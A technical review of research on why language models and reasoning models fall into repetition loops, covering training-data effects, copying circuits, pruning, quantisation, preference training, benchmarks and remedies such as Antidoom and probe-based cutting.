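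Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how training data affects repetition. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal documents and scientific papers, and sorted the passages in each by the share of word pairs that repeat. They then split each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. The models' output also contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training data.

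Repetitive passages may differ from others in subject and style too, so the researchers also ran an experiment on whole collections. During training, they hid repeated word sequences from the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier words, with a probability of 60%. For comparison, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. These are the results for Wikipedia text under greedy decoding:

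| Training | Repeated 4-grams in the output | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 2.1% | 28.3 |
| (Human text) | 0.3% | |

Hiding the repeats nearly removed the problem, but the model became worse at predicting human writing, because people repeat themselves for good reasons. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia. About half were grammatical repeats, and about a quarter were words tied to the article's theme. When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, its predictions got noticeably worse only for the theme words. A model thus learns to copy because copying helps it predict words such as the name of a person in a biography.

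They also retested the remedy that Fu and colleagues proposed, which merges high-inflow word pairs into single tokens. Merging all such pairs affected 31% of the training words and lowered the share of repeated 4-grams from 32.6% to 28.4%. Merging only the pairs that repeated within a sentence affected 8% of the words and lowered the share slightly further, to 27.1%. Merging an equal number of high-inflow pairs chosen at random raised the share to 37.6%. The remedy seems to work because it removes repetition from the training data, and inflow itself seems to contribute little.

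Larger models repeat less, up to a point. In Meta's OPT models, repetition fell steeply up to 6.7 billion parameters and much more slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated a great deal. Fine-tuning also affects repetition. Llama 2 7B repeated 48% of its word pairs before fine-tuning, 15% after fine-tuning on instructions with little repetition, and 54% after fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia. The two sets of instructions differ in more than repetition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden words.

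### Circuits that copy

That experiment also supports the second explanation, since copying mechanisms are less useful to a model that has no access to repeats during training. The best-known such mechanism is the induction head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

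Suppose the text so far is "Engineers are checking the cables. Engineers", and count each word as a token.

1. At the first "are", another attention head has recorded that the preceding token was "Engineers".
2. At the second "Engineers", the induction head matches the current token against such records and finds the one at "are".
3. The head raises the score of "are" as the next token.

If the decoding rule picks "are", the same steps promote "checking", then "the", then "cables". After the second copy of the sentence, every token has two earlier matches. After the third, every token has three, and so on.

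Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and stress that it holds for any A and B. They had traced the two-head mechanism in small two-layer models. In larger models, where tracing is much harder, they identified induction heads by their copying behaviour. Because the rule does not depend on what the tokens are, it can sustain a loop in familiar text as easily as in strange text.

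The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which disabling the same heads showed that models depend on them to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. It also describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", according to which a loop begins when these heads dominate the scores so much that the other heads have little influence. If this theory is right, a model's tendency to loop would depend on the balance between its copying heads and the rest.

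Copying heads are probably only part of the mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found two mechanisms that sustain repetition. One operates when the prompt sets up a pattern to copy, and relies on a specialised circuit that develops late in training.

### Repetition features and single neurons

Layers of simple units called neurons lie between the attention heads. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become active when text repeats and compared their positions with those of induction heads. The two were concentrated in the same layers in Gemma-2B, but not in Pythia-2.8B or Llama 3.2 3B. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found that these neurons often amplify the output of induction heads.

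In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. These programs split a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers first located the layers that contribute most to continuing a text such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack" with another "Jack". They then amplified the features in those layers one by one and kept those that made the output highly repetitive.

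In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying all the selected features raised the average repetition score on requests for lists from 0.28 to 0.62. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features gave 0.29. Some of the rise to 0.62 was expected, since the researchers had selected the features for this effect. Switching the features off, which is a fairer test, lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19. On ordinary factual questions, where the model repeated little to begin with, the score fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

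Lazaridis and colleagues permanently changed the Gemma 4 models. They edited neurons in the two smallest models and the largest. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In that model, they switched off experts instead. They chose the edits using eight prompts that ask for long lists, then tested them with new random seeds and on six other prompts.

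| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 outputs used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 held-out outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | one neuron's effect reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | one neuron reversed, another amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | three neurons switched off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |
| 26B | three of 3,840 experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |

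The single-neuron edit in the first row did not work well on the held-out prompts. It stopped five loops but caused three new ones, and fewer outputs ended naturally. The two-neuron version prevented more loops, but its lists were less complete, with the share of correct items falling from 80% to 70%. The three-neuron edit to E4B worked best and beat all five random edits of the same size. The edit to the 26B model did no better than random ones.

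Even the successful results are limited in scope. Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of the original ones, and every loop occurred on those four. With larger token limits, the two bigger models mostly replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction. In Qwen3.5-4B, from another company, reversing 100 neurons cut looping outputs from 181 to 104 out of 400, according to Liquid AI's detector, but 34 of the 104 were new loops.

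The method for finding candidate neurons was also unstable. When the researchers repeated it on other looping outputs from the same model, its top-ranked layer was never the one they had selected. They conclude that their edits can change a model's tendency to loop but do not identify a universal loop circuit.

*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (Jha, 2026) describes a similar attempt that failed. Claude Opus 5.5 designed an edit to four attention heads in a reasoning model that looped. The edit raised the number of problems solved from 71 to 81 on the 120 programming problems used to develop it, but lowered the number from 74 to 68 on 124 new problems. The loops evidently depend on the weights, but nobody has found a small part of the network that controls them across tasks.

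### A comparison of 17 models

The experiments so far involved a few models at a time. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 models that different groups had trained independently. The test gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, drops the oldest of the three and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

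The test continues until the model settles on one token or fails to settle. For instance, if the model predicts a third line break after two in a row, it will produce line breaks forever. Vera Zúñiga ran the test from 96 random starts per model and recorded the share $\phi$ that ended on a self-repeating token. A model counts as a "funnel" if $\phi$ is at least 0.30 and at least 30% of its starts lead to the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and they came from seven families trained on five collections of text.

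Several families had learned from the same collection, the Pile, which makes it possible to hold the data fixed. At around 150 million parameters, the results were:

| Model | Share of starts that end on a self-repeating token |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.43 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.05 |
| RWKV | 0.00 |
| Mamba | 0.00 |

Model size doesn't explain the gap between Pythia and GPT-Neo. The share stayed between 0.37 and 0.80 in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and at or below 0.05 in GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion. Both families come from the same laboratory and use the standard transformer design, so broad differences in architecture don't explain the gap either.

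Six of those seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models most often arrived at the same token, the line break. The Pythia models then kept producing line breaks, while the GPT-Neo models went on to something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token a model tends to arrive at, and that something in the weights determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

Two further checks gave the data account little support, though neither is decisive. A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed scored 0.43, against 0.46 for the original. But that version is smaller, so the model went through much of it a second time, which reintroduced repetition. Inflow also failed to predict the tokens on which models ended. The token had very high inflow in 12 of 13 models, but it had more inflow than most tokens of similar frequency in only one. Li and colleagues'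 retest had already given the data account little support.

The census shows that models with the same training set can behave differently on this test. It does not rule out an effect of repetition in the data, because Vera Zúñiga compared finished models and did not change their data. Training schedule, tokeniser and data order vary between families, and any of them could explain the differences. The test is also artificial, so its figures are not loop rates for real prompts. When the context was 16 tokens instead of two, $\phi$ fell to zero in four of the six models that Vera Zúñiga tried, and a nine-token prefix was enough to change a model's classification.

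### Pruning and lower precision

Changes made after training allow a cleaner comparison because the training data and prompts can stay the same. Pruning, for example, removes parts of a network to save memory and time. Lee and colleagues removed either whole layers of a Llama model (depth pruning) or units within its layers (width pruning), fine-tuned what was left, and compared the pruned models with the original on Wikipedia passages. Under greedy decoding, both kinds of pruning raised the share of looping outputs from 26.6% to more than 63%. Under nucleus sampling, the share rose from 5.9% to 12.4% after width pruning and to 15.4% after depth pruning.

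Standard tests of knowledge and perplexity can miss this damage. Lee and colleagues attribute it to two effects of training a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The smaller network gives some probability to tokens that the larger one would have given almost none, and some of these tokens can start a loop. It also often puts most of the probability on one token where the larger network spread it about evenly over several, so it has fewer ways to leave a loop once it is in one.

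Jha studied more severe pruning in Ornith-1.5, an open reasoning model with 122 billion parameters. Each of its layers has 256 experts, and Jha kept 64. The experiment also separates pruning from quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The models attempted the same 120 programming problems, with a limit of 16,384 tokens:

| Version | Problems solved | Outputs that looped until the limit |
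|---|---|---|
| All experts, 4 bits | 110 | 0 |
| All experts, 2 bits | 107 | 0 |
| A quarter of the experts, 2 bits | 71 | 44 |

The remaining experts were byte-identical to those in the full 2-bit version, so removing the others must have caused the loops. Chance also affected whether an answer looped. On 130 other problems, with a presence penalty in place, Jha stopped answers that looped or reached the limit and tried again, up to three attempts per problem. The number solved rose from 89 to 104, and only nine problems ended in a loop.

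Quantisation causes loops in some models. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) reduced the precision of two Qwen3 models from 16 bits to 2. They counted an output as looping if a run of 20 tokens occurred at least four times within 1,024 tokens. On hard science questions, loops became somewhat more common in the 32-billion-parameter model and much more common in the 8-billion-parameter one. Across models and tests, larger rises in loop rate went with larger falls in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85.

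Even on grade-school maths problems, the 2-bit version of the smaller model often looped. It finished its reasoning only 27% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the 2-bit version of the larger model. At full precision, both models solved about 96% of these problems, so the problems are unlikely to have been the cause.

Jha's 2-bit model with all its experts never looped, so low precision alone does not always cause loops. The two studies differed in model size and design, quantisation method and tasks, and they don't show which of these differences matters.

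Users also report that compressed models loop more. Jha cites the description of one pruned version of GLM-5.2, in which its maker reports about twice the loop rate of the original and says that changing the sampling settings fixed the looping. Unlike the measurements above, this user's report does not come from a controlled comparison.

### Training on preferences

Developers often finish a model by training it on answers that people or other models have ranked. This training rewards the model for scoring preferred answers above rejected ones, where an answer's score reflects the probability the model assigns to it. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can end with the model repeating a single token.

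The training objective depends only on the difference between scores. If a preferred answer scores −1.0 and a rejected one −1.5, the difference is 0.5. If training lowers both by 30, to −31.0 and −31.5, the difference is still 0.5, but both answers are now extremely improbable, and other outputs have become more probable. The researchers found that training had added nearly the same shift to the model's internal state at every position and for every prompt. When that shift made one token likely enough, the model repeated it regardless of the prompt.

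After Llama 2 7B was trained to rank answers about driving, it put the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen cases, but 96% of its outputs were degenerate, almost all of them repetitions of the fragment "textt". Trained with the same objective, 14 of 17 base models collapsed. Twelve repeated one token, and two cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy of a model reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not. In the collapsed Llama model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores reduced degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to zero.

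Common methods are much less likely to cause collapse at their usual settings. Training Llama 2 7B on a general set of ranked answers with the objective that caused the collapses left 99% of its outputs repetitive or nearly empty. The figure was 3% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, and stayed low with three times as much training. SimPO, a related method, gave 0.7% at its usual setting but 80% when the researchers trained all of the model's weights for three times as long. SimPO caused no collapse when they started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, as developers normally do.

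### Separating the model from the input

In these experiments, the loop rate changed while the prompts stayed the same. Jha's pruned model looped on 44 problems, and the full model looped on none of them. Pruning doesn't change a model's training data, so those problems were as familiar to the pruned model as to the full one. A monitor that treated each of those loops as a sign of unfamiliar input would have been detecting an effect of the pruning.

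A higher background rate also weakens the evidence from each loop, even if unfamiliar inputs do cause more of them. Suppose that 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that compressing a model adds five percentage points to its loop rate on every kind of input. The figures are invented:

| | Familiar inputs that loop | Unfamiliar inputs that loop | Share of loops with an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
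| Before compression | 0.5% | 5% | 53% |
| After compression | 5.5% | 10% | 17% |

Before compression, 10,000 inputs would lead to 50 loops on unfamiliar inputs and 45 on familiar ones. After compression, they would lead to 100 and 495. The monitor would detect over six times as many loops, but each loop would be a much weaker sign that the input was unfamiliar.

To interpret a loop, an operator therefore needs to know how often that model loops on ordinary inputs, at the precision and decoding settings in use. The operator can measure this by running a fixed set of ordinary prompts several times before and after every change to the model. Because the prompts stay the same, if the rate rises by more than chance would explain, the change to the model is responsible.

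## Why do reasoning models loop?

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Loops had become less common in chat models as the models grew and their training data improved, but they returned once developers began training models to reason at length. Most providers of open reasoning models now advise users to run them at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) links loops to the training text. Chains of thought contain many steps that lead back to an earlier point, such as restating the problem or dropping an approach and starting again, and a model that has learned these steps can take them too often.

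The researchers tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. For each problem they generated 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. A looser rule, requiring only 10 occurrences of a 10-token run, would have raised the rate for QwQ-32B from 4% to 49%. But when they read answers that only the looser rule flagged, nearly all were false positives, such as answers that repeatedly used one long algebraic expression.

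| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within a model family, larger models looped less, and all models looped less at higher temperatures. The chat versions of some of these models barely looped, and when a chat version did loop, its reasoning counterpart looped more.

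The most telling comparison is between QwQ-32B and the two OpenThinker3 models distilled from it. Distillation, a common way to make a small reasoning model, means training it (the student) on text written by a larger model (the teacher). A student that learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, but the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped on 30% of its answers and QwQ-32B on 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. To find out how these errors lead to loops, they built an artificial task in which they knew the correct probabilities.

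### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in its working a teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates an earlier fact with probability $p$. The correct step is one of $n$ possibilities, all equally common in the training data, and the student cannot tell from the context which one applies. Let $q_0$ be the probability that the student gives to restating and $q_i$ the probability that it gives to step $i$. Training minimises

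$$-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

and the minimum is at $q_0=p$ and $q_i=(1-p)/n$. The student learns the right probability for restating, but has to divide the rest among all the steps it cannot tell apart. If $p$ is 0.3 and $n$ is 5, restating has a probability of 0.3 and each possible step only 0.14. The teacher moved forward 70% of the time, but greedy decoding makes the student restate. If that brings it back to the same decision, it restates again. With these numbers, three indistinguishable steps are already enough to cause the problem.

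The artificial task is to write out a walk from a start to a goal through a small network of numbered points. The start leads to a junction, and from there five separate paths lead to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model receives a list of the connections, with the numbers shuffled each time. In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The hard choice is at the junction, because it is the only point with more than one way forward.

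Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters on two million such walks. Under greedy decoding, it moved back and forth between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of new networks, although picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. At higher temperatures it looped much less but did no better than chance, because none of its training walks tried a wrong path and then turned back. After the researchers added walks that did, the retrained model reached the goal 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, but its walks averaged 67 points, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

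This is why they call temperature a stopgap. Raising it helps the model leave a loop, but the right step still has too little probability, so the model wastes many moves before taking it. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models mostly stop looping at high temperatures, but their chains of thought remain much longer than their teacher's.

How hard a step is depends on the model as well as the problem. When the paths were shorter, the same transformer learned which way to go at the junction and almost never looped. Pipis and colleagues also trained smaller versions on a variant with short paths. Under greedy decoding, the full twelve-layer model never returned from the junction to the start, while a two-layer model did so about 10 times per walk and a one-layer model about 53 times.

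An answer from OpenThinker3-1.5B seems to show this mechanism. The model had to pair up twelve letters, sort each pair alphabetically and find the probability that the last pair in the sorted list contains G. It counted the pairings correctly, then repeatedly stated that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher, at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained an idea needed for the solution, compared with only one of the student's.

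### The same mistake at every return

Loops also appeared when no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk follows one of the five paths at random to its end and returns to the start if the path was wrong. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted, so it usually favoured the same path slightly from one visit to the junction to the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the model repeatedly walked down the same wrong path. It reached the goal in 44% of cases.

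Self-reinforcement does not fully explain this. The model's top choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time, and its second choice stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so the model could not have been copying an earlier decision to take it.

Raising the temperature worked much better here, increasing the success rate to about 99%. At a temperature of 1, the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Sampling is therefore a reasonable remedy when the errors in the probabilities are small. The model also stopped looping, even under greedy decoding, when the training walks were slightly more likely to take untried paths. This suggests that developers could reduce loops by distilling from text in which a new approach follows each failure.

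OpenThinker3-1.5B also repeated a mistake on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. An error led it to a contradiction, and it started again and repeated the error and the contradiction several more times. Continuing from just after the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the error in all 50 sampled continuations, and the student in 19 of 50. Later in the answer, the student got stuck listing the same sums. Given the text up to that point, the teacher also got stuck in all five of its greedy continuations. Even a model that rarely loops can loop when it has to continue text that is already repetitive.

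Self-reinforcement then makes a loop of either kind harder to leave. Pipis and colleagues found that very little training data can produce this effect. In the task with the hard choice, they replaced one training walk in 1,000 with a walk that only bounced between the start and the junction. The probability of jumping back then climbed towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those walks it had stayed near 0.3. A few heavily repetitive documents in ordinary training data might have a similar effect on large models, though the experiment did not test that.

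The artificial task leaves out a great deal. Real reasoning does not divide neatly into steps with known probabilities, and Pipis and colleagues say that several forces probably act on a real model at once. (The revised paper also corrects a training error in these experiments, so some of its figures differ from those of December 2025.)

### Tasks that provoke loops

Duan and colleagues instead started from the tasks, building a benchmark called LoopBench with 100 problems of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, often to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are logic and planning problems with many dependent steps: the Tower of Hanoi, routes through a grid with obstacles, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The instructions require the model to write out every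 step.

They ran open models at three temperatures with a mild repetition penalty. These are some of the results at a temperature of 0.6:

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 19% | 1% |
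| Qwen3-8B-base | no instruction training | 21% | 2% |

Every type of model produced numerical loops (repeating digits), but statement loops (repeating sentences) occurred mostly in reasoning models. Commercial models from 2025 looped less. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of the problems, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash looped on 23%.

Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. An output counts as a numerical loop if its repeating digits fill more than 500 tokens, on the grounds that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of the paper's sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model that gave this answer with one digit per token would be counted as looping.

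Duan and colleagues found no clear link between loops and a model's size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating the two kinds of loop resolves much of the disagreement. As the Qwen3 models grew from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell from 10% to 5% to 4%, but numerical loops rose from 19% to 22% to 26%, so the total hardly changed. However, distillation does not always make a model prone to loops. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from a later DeepSeek model looped on 15% of the problems, about half the rate of the original.

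Higher temperatures usually reduced looping. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61% at a temperature of 0.1 to 4% at 1, while numerical loops only halved, from 31% to 15%. In Phi-4-reasoning, however, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39%.

Digit loops and statement loops also begin differently. In long calculations, correct working can already contain stretches of repeating digits, which fill the recent text until the model continues them. Statement loops begin when the model cannot make progress but keeps writing, starting more and more sentences with words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe". Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping answers with 50 others and found that the frequency of these words, and the model's attention to them, peaked just before the loop.

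Researchers attribute the persistence of loops to what they call V-shaped attention. A model pays most attention to the first few tokens of a text and to the most recent ones, so a plot of attention against position is high at both ends and low in the middle. When the recent text is all repetition, the model attends mainly to the repetition, and the middle of its reasoning has little influence that could break the loop. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers measured the attention pattern but did not change it to see whether the loops stopped.

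To show that meaning repeats before wording does, they sorted the sentences of an answer into 200 groups by the similarity of the model's internal activity for each sentence. In the looping answers they present from two models, the text began to cycle through the same few groups while the wording still varied, and verbatim repetition came later. They used this early sign to build a predictor of loops, which a later section assesses.

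### Cutting out the repetition

Loops in reasoning models can use a lot of computation, since the provider has to generate every repeated token. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the output was repetitive in three small distilled DeepSeek models. They split each chain of thought at its blank lines and marked a passage as repetitive, or "word salad", if a separate program rated it almost identical in meaning to an earlier one. Under greedy decoding, repetitive passages made up 57% to 63% of the tokens the models wrote on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

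Repetition also occurred on easy problems. On grade-school maths problems, about 24% of the passages from the 7-billion-parameter model were repetitive under greedy decoding, though it solved 90% of the problems. The 24% is a share of passages rather than answers, and one endless answer contains as many passages as dozens of short ones. The model's answers averaged 758 tokens and the limit was 32,000, so fewer than 1% of answers looping to the limit could account for a quarter of the text.

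Xie and colleagues report that a model rarely escapes once it starts to repeat itself, but this depends on the temperature. They marked the point in each answer where sustained repetition began. Under greedy decoding, 96% of the passages that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after this point on the science questions were nearly identical to earlier text. At a temperature of 0.6, the share was 43% on the science questions and 22% on a set of competition maths problems.

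Their remedy uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity at each blank line as input. They call the model "self-aware" because the probe can tell repetitive passages from others, but this shows only that the model's internal state differs during a loop. When the probe flags two long passages in a row, or five short ones, the program deletes the latest passage, adds a sentence about focusing on the core problem, and lets the model continue for a few thousand tokens.

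On the science questions under greedy decoding, this reduced the average length of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 12,974 tokens to 6,027, while accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At a temperature of 0.6, it saved 14% of the tokens with no change in accuracy. Some answers started looping again after the cut.

When Xie and colleagues cut off answers to grade-school problems at a temperature of 0.6, without the added sentence and extra tokens that let the model continue, accuracy dropped from 89.8% to 78.2%. At least 11% of the answers must therefore have been on their way to a correct result when the program interrupted them. Letting the model continue restored accuracy to 89.7%, so a false alarm does little harm if the model can continue, and much more if the answer ends there.

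### Retraining the token that starts the loop

Antidoom, the training method from Liquid AI mentioned earlier, tries to stop loops from starting. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes how it works:

1. The model answers prompts chosen to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program finds answers in which a passage of some length repeats at least four times, and locates the first token of the first repeat.
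3. The program takes up to 20 plausible alternatives to that token from the model's own most probable candidates.
4. Training makes the alternatives more probable than the original token at that one position, and holds the probabilities of all other tokens close to their old values.

For example, if a model writes "So x is 7. Let me check. So x is 7", the target is the second "So", and the alternatives might include "Substituting" and "Since". Using many alternatives keeps the training from replacing one overused word with another. The program also limits how often common words such as "Wait" and "So" appear among the targets, because suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse.

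Liquid AI reports that the method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's share of looping answers from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. In an early version of its own LFM2.5-2.6B, the share fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. Both models' test scores rose. The company attributes the gains in its own model entirely to the reduction in loops, since the training data contains nothing new about mathematics or programming. Training for too long often created new loops. As the test by Lazaridis and colleagues showed, an answer that no longer loops may still run to the length limit.

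Before the training, LFM2.5-2.6B looped less and scored better as the temperature rose. Afterwards, it scored worse at a temperature of 1 than at low temperatures. High temperatures therefore seem to have helped this model mainly by reducing loops, although developers have often credited them with helping a model explore different solutions.

Loops usually start with less distinctive words than "Wait" or "But". In LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common first token of a repeat was "the", at 11% of cases, while "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together accounted for 8%. This is compatible with the finding by Duan and colleagues, who counted such words in the text leading up to a loop. A monitor that looked only for loops starting with "Wait" would miss nearly all of them.

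### Gibberish without repetition

A chain of thought can also turn into gibberish without repeating anything. Developers have to watch for this during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more probable. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two automatic checks that the company Zyphra used while training an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

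Zyphra checked for gibberish by counting rare tokens. Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number, and Zyphra treated the highest-numbered tenth as a rough stand-in for rarely used tokens. A rise in their share of the model's output often came before other signs of trouble. The measure takes little compute but is crude, since a rare token may be a technical term or a valid word in a less common language. Zyphra used it only to alert its staff.

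During training, the repetition check compresses the output piece by piece. If any piece shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the whole attempt earns no reward, even if the final answer is correct. The check cannot catch gibberish, because random text compresses badly. It can also miss long loops. The compressor searches only the previous 1,024 bytes for repeats. With a vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, each token takes at least three bytes, so this window holds at most about 340 tokens. A reasoning step longer than that could recur word for word without the compressor finding the earlier copy.

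Washbourne and colleagues cancel the reward so that the model gets no encouragement to produce repetitive text that happens to end in a correct answer. The same reasoning applies to gibberish, because the reward depends on the final answer and training applies it to the whole attempt. For most of the training, Zyphra weighted each attempt by

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\bar r}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the average over 16 attempts at the same problem. If eight attempts succeed, each has a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, it has a weight of 15. Suppose that this one attempt contains a stretch of gibberish. Training then makes the gibberish more probable along with the useful reasoning, and does so most strongly on the hardest problems, where successes are rarest. The formula shows how gibberish could spread during training, but not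 how often it does.

### Hard or unfamiliar?

Pipis and colleagues tested whether models loop more on harder problems. From each of the four AIME exams, they took the five problems that a model solved most often at a temperature of 0.8 and the five it solved least often. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. With equal numbers of hard and easy problems, about 80% of the loops would come from the hard ones, so a loop from this model is fairly good evidence that the problem is hard.

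The Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then kept generating statements that they would present it in plain text. They reached the answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to loop this way.

Difficulty and unfamiliarity are hard to separate in these results. All the problems come from one contest and look much alike, but a model may find some of them hard because its training data contained few similar ones. The path-finding task avoids this ambiguity because its test networks, though new, came from the same generator as the training networks. The model still looped on them, so a loop does not require an unfamiliar kind of input. Unfamiliar input could still cause one, since a model with little relevant training may be unable to tell which of several next steps is right.

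LoopBench shows that difficulty, too, is only part of the explanation. At a temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of the LoopBench problems but on only two of the 30 AIME problems from 2025. The LoopBench problems include standard textbook exercises such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi, but these versions require hundreds or thousands of similar steps, which gives a model many chances to make a mistake or fall into a pattern.

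A model can even create the impasse itself. In one loop that Xie and colleagues recorded, the same 7-billion-parameter model correctly added 6,270 and 3,737 to get 10,007, but then made an error while checking the sum step by step and got 9,997. The passages it generated next were about why the two results differed.

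## Do long contexts and long agent runs cause loops?

People often blame loops on length, which can mean the length of a model's input, its output or the history of its own actions. A question about a 300-page contract comes with a long input, and a request for a novel calls for a long output. A long history builds up in an agent, a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools such as a search engine. The program adds each action and its result to the model's context, which is all the text the model can use when it chooses the next token. These cases differ for a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, because a document longer than anything in the training data is unfamiliar at least in its length, while a long output can follow from an ordinary request.

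### How repeated text keeps a loop going

For every token in the context, each attention head computes a key, which it uses to find the token again, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. To process position $t$, the head computes a query $q_t$, compares it with every key $k_i$, and gives position $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

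where $d$ is the length of the query. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights. To avoid repeating work, the program keeps old keys and values in a key-value cache.

In *LoopGuard*, Xu and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why loops last. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, the query and key at position $t$ are nearly the same as those $P$ tokens earlier. In many current models, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, which is also unchanged. The head therefore spreads its attention as it did one cycle before, passes on the same information, and helps produce the same token. The argument assumes that the text already repeats, so it doesn't explain how a loop starts.

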